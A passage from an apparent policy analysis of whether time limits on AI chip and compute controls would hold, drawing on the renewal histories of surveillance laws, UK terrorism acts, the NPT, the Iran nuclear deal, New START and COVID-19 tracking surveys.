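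Emily Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that expiry dates entrench counterterrorism powers. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, shows how that can happen. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, including Section 215, which let investigators obtain business records with an order from a secret court.

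For most of these powers, the sunset served as a trial period, after which Congress made them permanent. The expiry date had made it easier for doubtful members to vote for them in 2001. By 2006 the agencies were accustomed to the powers and could point to cases where they had used them, while people whose records the government had searched usually didn't know, so they couldn't complain.

Secrecy also undermined the later reviews of Section 215. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) relied on the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended it in 2009, 2010 and 2011, when the public and many members of Congress didn't know about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. A legislature can't learn much from a trial period if it doesn't know how the government is using the power.

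Chip controls are less secret than phone surveillance, because exporters know when they don't get a licence. But the reasons for a control may be classified. An on-chip mechanism could also send information to the government in ways that owners can't see, and a legislature would then have the same difficulty at renewal as it does with phone surveillance.

Britain's temporary laws against terrorism from Northern Ireland took longer, 26 years, to become permanent. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The Act was to last six months, but Parliament extended it, passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and voted every year on whether to continue. In 1996 Lord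 Lloyd, a senior judge, recommended a permanent law that would remain even if peace came to Northern Ireland. Parliament passed one, the Terrorism Act, in 2000.

In 1922, Northern Ireland's parliament passed a Special Powers Act that was set to last one year. It kept renewing the act and made it permanent in 1933.

The Labour Party voted against renewing Britain's 1974 powers for more than a decade from 1983, but the Conservative government had a majority and won each time. In a parliamentary system, the government that wants to keep a power usually controls the vote on it, whereas an American president may face a hostile or deadlocked Congress. The chance of renewal therefore depends partly on the constitution, and an identical chip law would be more likely to expire in the United States than in Britain.

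Britain kept using temporary measures even after it passed the permanent law. The law's special provisions for Northern Ireland expired in 2007. Parliament replaced them with another law that allowed some trials without a jury for two years at a time, and renewed the arrangement eight times between 2009 and 2023.

### Renewal as a chance to change the rules

Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes a more favourable view of end dates. Lauenroth argues that Congress has to pass a new law to take back a permanent power, and the president will usually veto it, so opponents of the power need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If the power has an end date, the president needs Congress to renew it. A simple majority can then attach conditions, and the president must accept them or lose the power.

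Lauenroth's main example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected messages. Every version of the section has had an expiry date.

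Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012 without major changes. In January 2018 it added rules on searches for Americans' information, and in April 2024 it tightened them. FBI staff had to give a written reason for each such search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and auditors had to check the searches. Congress also banned nearly all searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime, but it did not add the warrant requirement that civil liberties groups had wanted for years.

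The 2018 renewal passed by 256 votes to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate. The 2024 votes were 273 to 147 and 60 to 34. All four majorities fell short of two-thirds, so Lauenroth infers that a president could have blocked the same protections with a veto if Congress had passed them separately. This is plausible but uncertain, because members were voting on a package that combined the protections with the surveillance powers. Some members probably voted no because the protections were too weak, and they might have supported a separate privacy bill. Others may have accepted the protections only to keep the surveillance powers.

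The end date also seems to have made officials more open. Before the 2024 renewal, the government declassified court opinions, internal rules and assessments of the FBI's searches, and officials argued their case in public. Lauenroth counts 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title on the legal website Lawfare in 2023, when the section was about to expire, compared with five in 2018. The FBI's misuse of the system was also in the news in 2023, which may explain part of the difference. Lauenroth accepts that these debates have usually started because of leaks and scandals rather than an approaching end date, but argues that the date makes Congress take the debates seriously.

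A sunset can also make Congress wait. Snowden's disclosures came in 2013, but Congress did not change Section 702 until January 2018, just after its term ran out. Lauenroth treats this timing as evidence that the sunset forced Congress to act, but it could equally be evidence that the sunset gave members a reason to wait more than four years. Not all amendments restrict the power. The 2024 law also increased the range of companies the government could order to help with surveillance, much as the 1962 renewal had widened the export controls.

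Berman and Lauenroth can both be right, because a legislature may improve the rules each time it renews a power and still never end it. For chips, renewals like those of Section 702 might bring stricter limits on what inspectors can see. That could help a chip owner worried about abuse a good deal, but it would help much less if the owner had agreed to the control because it was supposed to end.

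### Two war laws without end dates

Lauenroth also considers a security power with no expiry date. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Members said the wording was narrow and they could return to it later. Presidents have since cited the law nearly forty times to justify operations in countries including Somalia, Yemen, Libya and Niger. In 2014 President Obama used it against Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. Many members of Congress supported the campaign, but their leaders avoided a vote because it would have meant sharing the blame if the campaign went wrong.

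The second law, from 2002, authorised the war in Iraq. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Congress passed a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran, by 55 votes to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House, but President Trump vetoed it. The following year the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 law, but the Senate never voted on the repeal. Lauenroth argues that if the law had been about to expire, the same House votes would have been enough to end it, because renewal needs both houses.

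Members might not have voted the same way, though. Voting to repeal an old law that the military hardly uses is fairly safe, but voting against renewing one may look like abandoning troops in the field. Lauenroth recognises this for the 2001 law, and predicts that Congress would have been under overwhelming pressure in 2014 to renew it in an updated form. Even if so, Congress could have renewed the old text instead, as it did with export controls during the Korean War.

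Congress repealed the Iraq authorisation in the annual defence bill in December 2025, after 23 years, including more than a decade in which presidents hardly relied on it. The 2001 authorisation remains in force. These cases support the claim that a permanent power is hard to remove. They also show that its written limits can weaken as the people who hold the power reinterpret them. A permanent authority over chips would need some way to prevent this, such as a court that could rule on what the law allows.

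### How often governments renewed

The table gives the renewal counts for the laws with end dates.

| Law | First end date | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act, United States, 1798 | March 1801 | None | Lapsed |
| Export Control Act, United States, 1949 | 1951 | 7 | Another temporary Act replaced it in 1969 |
| Prevention of Terrorism Act, United Kingdom, 1974 | After six months | Regular votes and three new versions | A permanent Act replaced it in 2000 |
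| Section 215 of the Patriot Act, United States, 2001 | December 2005 | 9 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Export control emergency, United States, 2001 | August 2002 | 17 by August 2018 | Continued after the permanent Act |
| Section 702, United States, 2008 | December 2012 | At least 6 | Lapsed in June 2026 |

Renewal rates depend on whether short extensions count. Congress extended Section 215 at nine of its ten deadlines, although one extension came a day late. Five of the nine lasted about three months or less and mostly gave members more time to argue. If those five are excluded, Congress renewed the section at four of five deadlines. The total time a power lasted is a more useful figure because it doesn't depend on how extensions are counted. Section 215 and Section 702 each lasted about 18 years.

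The cloud company in the earlier example broke even on a control that lasted ten years, so a control with that record would have cost it far more than it gained. Even at the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a government that kept a compute cap for 18 years would still be renewing it after it had stopped restraining anyone.

Six laws are too few to reliably estimate how likely a chip law is to be renewed, and scholars study these six because they are famous. Temporary laws that lapse on time without controversy get little attention, so the usual examples probably make renewal look more common than it is. Most of the six are also American, and all but the two on exports concern terrorism, spying or dissent. A politician who lets a security power lapse risks being blamed for the next attack, while trade controls have opponents with more money and better lobbyists.

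The counts also cannot show what would have happened without a sunset. One comparison is the Alien Enemies Act, which the US Congress passed in the same month of 1798 as the Sedition Act, but with no end date. It lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion, and it is still law. President Trump used it in 2025 to deport Venezuelans. The comparison is rough because the two Acts also differed in scope. The Alien Enemies Act applied only in rare circumstances and only to foreigners, so few voters had a reason to demand its repeal.

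Counting renewals also doesn't show whether legislators learned anything, which was the benefit Gersen saw in temporary laws. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's empirical study, *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018), is about this purpose. A legislature could renew a chip control every time because it had examined the evidence and found the danger unchanged, or let one lapse without looking at any evidence.

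### Why some sunsets took effect

The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government. The Federalist Party, which controlled Congress, used it against newspaper editors who supported its rival, Thomas Jefferson. The Act was to expire on 3 March 1801, the last full day of Federalist President John Adams's term, so a successor from the other party would not inherit it. Jefferson won the election, an attempt to renew the Act failed in the House, and it expired on time.

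Here the end date protected the legislators who wrote it. Legislators who fear losing power have a sincere reason to want a control to end, and outsiders can check for that reason by looking at the electoral calendar. For the same reason, a chip control might be more believably temporary if it lapsed shortly after an election unless the new government and legislature both wanted to keep it.

Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020 for different reasons. The NSA had already shut down the phone records programme in 2019. A government oversight board reported that the programme had cost $100 million over four years and given the FBI new information only twice. Investigators had other ways to get business records, and they could keep using Section 215 in cases that had begun before the deadline. The House and Senate passed different bills to renew Section 215. President Trump, angry about the FBI's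 surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up.

Section 702 is the most recent case and is harder to explain, because intelligence agencies depend on it much more. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The two-year term Congress agreed in 2024 ended in April 2026. Members from both parties who wanted a warrant requirement refused a longer renewal and allowed only ten more days (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). Further short extensions kept the section in force until 12 June.

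By early June a three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting head of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it because they feared Pulte would misuse it. A dispute over an unrelated voting bill made agreement even harder, and Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) blames the president for linking the renewal to that bill, which could not pass. Attempts at a temporary extension also failed, with members of both parties opposed, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

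The section lapsed at midnight on 12 June. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this as the section's first expiry, although Lauenroth notes that Congress missed the April 2024 deadline by a few hours.

The surveillance continued because a special court approves the collection for a year at a time, and the law allows it to go on until the current approval runs out. Companies still had to hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told McDaniel that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to take any risk that Congress could have avoided. Elizabeth Goitein, who campaigns for stronger privacy protections, expected the court to deal quickly with any company that refused to comply.

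Congress had not renewed Section 702 by the middle of November, when Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which congressional leaders also plan to use for the new chip controls. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before the new Congress met in January, because he expected any later renewal to produce "a very different 702". The lapse has therefore given reformers more influence, as Lauenroth would predict, but the agencies have not yet had to do without the power.

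In both surveillance cases, politicians who normally disagree united because they distrusted the people who would use the power. A lapse also had little immediate effect, because investigators could continue old cases under Section 215 and the court's approval kept Section 702 running. The lapses in export control law after 1976 had little effect because presidents could replace the missing law with an emergency order. Apart from the Sedition Act, none of these lapses suddenly took away a power that the government was relying on, so legislators seem most willing to let a law expire when little will change immediately.

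If that pattern holds for chips, the expiry dates most likely to take effect are the ones that matter least to chip owners. Congress could easily let the proposed 18-month ban on selling the best chips to China lapse, because the Commerce Department would still have its permanent power to refuse licences. But if no other law restricted training runs, developers could start much larger ones as soon as a temporary limit expired. Legislators who thought those runs dangerous would then be under heavy pressure to renew the limit, whatever they had promised when they set the date.

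## What happened to arms treaties with and without end dates

A legislature can renew a chip law over the objections of the people it restricts, but a treaty needs the consent of the states it binds, and most treaties let them leave. The closest precedent for a lasting treaty on AI chips is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 for 25 years and became permanent in 1995. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead put end dates on most of its limits.

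### Why the NPT began with a 25-year term

The NPT allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits all members, including those five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

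The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent from the start. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how other states made them give up that demand. In 1967, Switzerland objected to non-nuclear states "tying their hands indefinitely" without guarantees that the nuclear states would disarm. West Germany and Italy also opposed a permanent treaty. These states didn't know how the bargain would turn out, and Koremenos's theory of treaty duration predicts a limited term under that kind of uncertainty.

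They didn't want a very short term either. Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution explains in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension and Prospects for the NPT 2026* (2025) that a short treaty would have given members little certainty about the future. A state has less reason to give up nuclear weapons if it may soon have to reconsider the decision.

The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that term, where a majority of the members would decide whether to make the treaty permanent, extend it for one fixed period or extend it for a series of periods. They could not choose to end it at once, though nobody knew what would happen if none of the three options won a majority.

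### The choice in 1995

The third option could work in two very different ways, according to *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026), written by one of South Africa's delegates. Either each new period would need a majority vote, or the treaty would continue automatically unless a majority voted to stop it.

| Option | What happens if members cannot agree at the end of a period |
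|---|---|
| Permanent extension | There are no periods, so the treaty continues |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends whether they agree or not |
| Successive periods, each needing a majority vote | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods that follow automatically unless a majority objects | The treaty continues |

The nuclear states and their allies wanted permanence. Many developing countries wanted successive periods of 25 years, so that they could judge at each renewal whether the nuclear states had kept their commitments. Canada collected signatures for permanence from 103 of the 175 members, a number that later rose to 111. But a vote might have been close. Du Preez reports that two advocacy groups reviewed the delegations' speeches and found only 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional permanence, with about 92 undecided or preferring something else.

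South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, found a compromise. Its diplomats had recommended extending the treaty for successive periods, but Deputy President Thabo Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk, so he decided to support making it permanent alongside a set of principles that would carry moral weight. Two officials, du Preez and Peter Goosen, worked out the principles overnight, and the conference president later used South Africa's proposal as the basis for negotiations.

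On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted a package of three decisions and a resolution without a vote. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, summarise what it contained:

- The first decision strengthened the reviews, with a conference every five years and three preparatory meetings before each one.
- The second set out principles and objectives, including a programme of action on disarmament.
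- The third made the treaty permanent.
- The resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which the Arab states had demanded because Israel had not joined the treaty.

Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the result "permanence with accountability". The members would give up the chance to let the treaty end, but they would meet in four years out of every five to check whether specific promises were being kept.

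The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that several governments objected as soon as the conference had adopted the package. Malaysia's delegate said that permanence gave the nuclear states "a carte blanche". Successive 25-year periods, the delegate argued, would also have been permanent in effect, but would have kept a legal basis for judging those states. Nigeria's delegate feared that the nuclear states would lose any urge to disarm quickly. Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", but the decision contained no condition that could end the treaty if the nuclear states broke their promises.

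Craig and colleagues attribute the outcome to American power. The United States had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats and it could put more pressure on them. They see the disarmament promises as a way for the losing side to save face, because none was binding. Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure had changed Mbeki's mind, but South Africa was only one of many states the United States lobbied.

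### What the nuclear states did afterwards

| Promise or goal in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 | States signed a treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so |
| Begin negotiating a ban on making nuclear material for weapons immediately | The UN's disarmament forum made no progress |
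| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals | The United States and Russia made deep cuts, but no treaty now limits their arsenals, and China is expanding its own |
| Create a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone exists, and Israel remains outside the NPT |

The arsenals did shrink after 1995. Malaysia's delegate said that year that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads between them. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) puts their current total at roughly 10,000, although the two counts may treat retired warheads differently. The end of the Cold War, rather than the treaty's permanence, explains much of this fall. But the figures also give little support to the idea that the end date had kept the nuclear states under pressure. By Malaysia's count, the two powers had 38,700 warheads when the treaty began in 1970, slightly fewer than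 when its first term ended.

The review conferences were supposed to replace the pressure of an end date. They work by consensus, so any member, including a nuclear state that the final document criticises, can block it. Two of the four conferences before 1995 reached some kind of consensus, as did two of the six since. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, considers the 2000 conference the only one to agree fully on both a review of the past and a plan for the future.

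That conference adopted 13 practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. Several nuclear states disavowed the steps at the next conference, in 2005. The 2010 conference reaffirmed them in a plan with 64 actions. Later conferences all failed to agree on a final document. The United States blocked one in 2015 over a proposed meeting about the Middle East, and Russia blocked one in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies.

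Members need to know what the nuclear states are doing to hold them to account. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability* describes two decades of attempts to obtain regular, comparable reports on warheads, missiles and nuclear material. The 2000 conference called for regular reports, but in the following decade only Russia and China submitted any. In 2011 a group of non-nuclear states gave the five nuclear states a draft reporting form. The five chose not to use it and produced a glossary of nuclear terms instead.

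The most recent NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026, again without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the document forward because he saw no consensus.

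An agreement would have done little for disarmament. The five nuclear states had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, including any call to begin disarmament negotiations, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also describes. The draft also lost a statement that the treaty's permanent extension did not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons. According to Rauf, the American delegation argued in its final speech that the treaty is named after non-proliferation, not disarmament.

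The nuclear states report only what they choose, and the consensus rule lets each of them block criticism. The other members cannot take away the nuclear states' special status. The 1995 package therefore made the treaty permanent but produced very little accountability. The treaty has still survived, with its members' legal obligations in force and the next conference due in 2031.

### Would a fixed term have been better?

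Nabil Fahmi, a former Egyptian foreign minister, told the PIR Center that permanently extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty was "a big mistake" because it removed all the pressure on the nuclear states to negotiate seriously. He would have preferred successive 25-year periods. Adlan Margoev, a researcher at MGIMO University in Moscow, considers what would have happened if the nuclear states had needed every non-nuclear member's consent in 2022 to extend the treaty for another 25 years. He doubts that Western delegates would have insisted on wording they knew Russia would reject.

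Others think a fixed term might have ended the treaty. Jeffrey Knopf, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, does not believe members would have renewed it again around 2020, and thinks the world might now have no NPT and little chance of replacing it. Du Preez also thinks renewal in 2022 may have been impossible. The date could have caused trouble too, because a 25-year term starting in 1995 would have expired in 2020, when the pandemic forced members to postpone their conference.

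Both sides pay too little attention to the voting rule. The treaty required a majority vote in 1995. If later renewals had used the same rule, the nuclear states would have needed 96 votes from today's 191 members, far fewer than Margoev imagines. Russia could block a final document alone in 2022, but under a majority rule it could not have ended the treaty alone. A renewal might well have passed, though a narrow vote would have damaged the treaty, which is why South Africa wanted to avoid a vote in 1995.

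The non-nuclear states also had less leverage than it seems. Fahmi says that no member wanted the treaty to end. Most non-nuclear states rely on it to keep their neighbours from building bombs, so refusing to renew it would have hurt them too. In 1995 they used the nuclear states' fear of a failed conference to win concessions, but these were only promises. Another renewal in 2020 might have produced more promises like these, with no better way to enforce them.

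Einhorn also argues that a permanent treaty gives its members less reason to prepare for its end, for example by building plants that enrich uranium for power stations but could also make material for bombs. Chatham House notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared. Permanence can't explain all of that, since many states had given up the idea of building them while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still temporary, and Craig and colleagues credit American pressure for much of the later success. Permanence also didn't stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and building a bomb.

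The argument for securing the treaty's survival is stronger, because losing the NPT would probably have been much worse than losing leverage that had achieved so little. But automatic 25-year periods were a third option, besides permanence and the treaty's likely end. They would have kept it in force through a deadlock and still given a dissatisfied majority a regular opportunity to end it.

### What the Iran deal limited, and for how long

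In the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted unusually thorough inspections and limits on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions in return. The limits ended in stages, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline* and The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* explain.

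| Time after the deal took effect | What would end |
|---|---|
| About 8 years | UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme; the ban on making advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| About 10 years | The ban on enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges; the UN Security Council's consideration of the issue |
| About 15 years | The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
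| 20 to 25 years | Some of the extra monitoring |
| Never | Iran's promise not to "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons |

Two of the dates also depended on conditions. Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) shows that the stage due in October 2023 could come earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The final stage, on 18 October 2025, would take effect only if the other parties had not restored the Security Council's old sanctions by then.

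Iran almost certainly would not have accepted the same limits permanently. As an NPT member, it claimed the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and the deal restricted it far more than the NPT restricts other members. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025), Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that even ten years had been too long and that the negotiators had ignored his wish for a shorter term. He said this after the deal had gone badly, so it is weaker evidence than a record from the talks would be. But when the United States demanded in 2025 that Iran permanently dismantle its enrichment programme, Iran did not agree.

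### Did the end dates or the withdrawal destroy the deal?

The end dates that helped win Iran's consent gave American critics one of their main arguments against the deal. Republicans complained from the beginning that it only postponed the danger. When President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" (The Iran Primer, *Exiting the Deal Part 1*). The White House argued in a statement that the deal was "at best delaying" Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons.

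The limits on enrichment were not due to begin relaxing until October 2023, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran complied at first but began to breach them in July 2019. By then the United States had been out of the deal for more than a year and had restored its sanctions. By July 2022 the head of the IAEA was describing the programme as "galloping ahead". The United States had left partly because the limits would start to end in 2023, and its departure led Iran to stop observing them four years before that.

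The remaining members tried to revive the deal and failed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In August Britain, France and Germany started a procedure called snapback, which restored the old UN sanctions on 28 September, less than three weeks before the deal's final date of 18 October. On that date, Iran's foreign ministry declared that Iran was no longer bound by the restrictions. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called the date "relatively meaningless", according to AFP's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* (2025).

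The withdrawal therefore did most of the damage. A permanent deal might have been easier to defend in Washington, but critics also objected to the money Iran got back and to Iran being allowed to enrich uranium at all. A president who disliked those terms could have left a permanent deal just as easily. Nobody can know how dangerous the end dates would have been, because the deal failed before they came. Iran might have expanded its programme as soon as it could, or the parties might have used the eight years to negotiate an extension.

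The final date did have one harmful effect. The Europeans would lose the power to restore the old sanctions once the Security Council closed the issue, so they had to use it by October or give it up. If the power to restore sanctions expires with the agreement, those who hold it have a reason to escalate just before the end, even if talks might still succeed.

Carnegie reports that allies of Hassan Rouhani, the Iranian president who signed the deal, also credit it with giving Iran ten years to strengthen its missiles and drones. The deal did not limit those weapons. Similarly, a treaty that capped AI training runs for ten years would leave states free to build power stations or improve their algorithms unless it restricted those too.

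### Treaties between two rivals

New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It had a ten-year term from 2011. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so. A further extension would have contradicted the treaty's terms, as the Russian scholar Alexey Arbatov told the PIR Center. The parties needed a new agreement by February 2026 and did not negotiate one. Russia, which had suspended its participation in 2023, later offered to respect the numerical limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

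Two arms treaties ended after the United States withdrew from them, even though neither had an end date. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles and allowed either party to withdraw with six months' notice. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States left in 2019. The United States had also withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002.

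| Agreement | Planned duration | How it ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 | 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 | 31 years |
| New START | 10 years, plus one extension of up to 5 | It expired in February 2026 | 15 years |
| Iran deal | In stages, mostly 8 to 25 years | The United States withdrew in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 | Just over 2 years with the United States taking part |
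| NPT | 25 years, then unlimited | Still in force | 56 years |

The permanent treaties in the table lasted longer, but five agreements are too few to show that permanence was the reason. New START and the INF Treaty both ended after relations between the United States and Russia had broken down. The main difference was that the United States had to announce its withdrawal from the INF Treaty, explain it and take the blame, while New START expired without either government acting, and each could blame the other for the lack of a successor.

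### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

A chip agreement between the United States and China would resemble New START or the INF Treaty in that either country could end it alone, so its survival would depend mostly on whether both still wanted it. An end date would matter mainly as a deadline for renegotiation. The parties could reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by letting the limits continue while they negotiated, which New START's terms did not allow after its single extension.

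A worldwide chip treaty would look more like the NPT. A few states would have most of the advanced chips, and many others would accept limits in exchange for promises, perhaps of access to AI services. The MIRI draft borrows the wording of its review clause from the NPT and initially gives the United States and China a veto over any change, so its other members could end up like the non-nuclear states. They should be wary of trading a say over renewal for unenforceable promises. A yearly benefit, such as a guaranteed supply of computing power, would protect them better, because they could stop complying if the benefit stopped.

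Non-nuclear states wanted the NPT to continue for their own security, so they could not easily threaten to end it. A state that saw a chip treaty mainly as a limit on its economy could make that threat more credibly. Renewable terms would give that state more leverage than the non-nuclear states had, but they would also make the treaty more likely to end.

Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much as they count centrifuges or weigh uranium, but better algorithms would be much harder to detect. The Iran deal could offer an early release because the IAEA had an established method for concluding that all of a country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and the deal named the official who would report it. The MIRI draft sets conditions for lifting its halt, but there is no agreed test for whether they have been met and no one is assigned to apply one.

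The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how fast the technology changes. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did in 1970, so the NPT's inspectors can still look for the same quantities. If the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold in the three years between the MIRI draft's conferences and 243-fold in the five years between the NPT's. In the eight years before the Iran deal's first nuclear limits were due to relax, it would fall more than 6,500-fold.

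A chip treaty would therefore need a way to change its limits quickly, whether or not it had an end date. The NPT's members have tried to keep a permanent treaty up to date through conferences that require consensus, but they have not agreed on a final document since 2010. A chip treaty with the same procedure could stay in force for decades after its limits had stopped restraining anyone.

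## Whether a time limit wins acceptance from the public, firms and states

Several states refused permanent limits on their nuclear programmes but accepted temporary ones. An end date may have different effects on voters, chip companies and governments whose data centres run on American chips. Evidence comes from experiments in which people judged a policy with or without a time limit, and from what companies and governments have said about chip controls. The experiments give mixed results, and the chip companies' published objections are mostly about issues other than how long the controls last.

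### Surveys on phone tracking

The best result for supporters of time limits comes from Britain in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,810 people in late March 2020 and 1,446 in mid-April. Each person read about one way of using phones to trace infections. In the mild scheme, people could choose to download a government app that warned them if they had been near somebody infected. In the severe scheme, the government tracked every mobile phone, nobody could opt out, and the authorities could use the data to fine or arrest people who broke the lockdown.

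The University of Bristol's *UK public supports usage of tracking technology and immunity passports* reports that about 70% of respondents accepted the mild scheme and about 65% accepted the severe one. The researchers then asked those who had refused whether they would accept the scheme if the government deleted the data after six months. Enough said yes to raise acceptance of both schemes above 75%.

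At least one in six of those who had refused the mild scheme therefore changed their minds. But the researchers asked only people who had refused, so acceptance could only rise. If the deletion rule had put off 7% of those who had already accepted the mild scheme, perhaps because they thought health officials would need the data for longer, it would have lost as many people as it won. Some people also give way when asked again and offered any concession at all. A comparison group given a trivial offer would have shown how many did so.

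The British offer covered the data but did not include ending the tracking. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) tested an offer in Germany to stop the tracking as well. Between 55% and 64% of people accepted the schemes at first, and the gap between the mild and severe schemes almost disappeared once people considered this offer and other safeguards. For chips, the British offer would correspond to requiring the government to delete location records after six months, and the German offer to requiring the location checks themselves to stop.

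In Australia, the share of people who downloaded a tracking app was well below the share who had said they would accept tracking. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, used the British method with 1,990 people in April 2020 and found that 62% to 70% accepted tracking before hearing about any time limit. The government launched a real app later that month. The law required the government to destroy the app's data once the app was no longer effective, which is a conditional ending. Only 44% of the people Garrett and colleagues surveyed in May and June had downloaded it. Uptake might have been lower without the law, but the promise clearly didn't bring in everyone who had said yes to a hypothetical app. Those who never intended to download it most often gave privacy as their main reason.

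### When researchers assign the time limit at random

Researchers can avoid the flaw in the British survey by randomly assigning people different versions of a policy. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features at once, which lets researchers separate their effects. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues ran one with 1,883 American smartphone owners in June 2020 (*Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). Each person read a short news article about a tracing app. In some versions, the app would expire when the national public health agency declared the pandemic over. In others, it would expire when scientists had found a successful vaccine. The rest didn't mention expiry.

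The expiry conditions had no statistically significant effect on how likely people said they were to download the app. Only the location of the data had a significant effect: storing it on users' phones instead of a central server raised the likelihood by 5.4 percentage points. Lewandowsky and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that people in Britain cared more about how long the government kept the data than about where it was stored.

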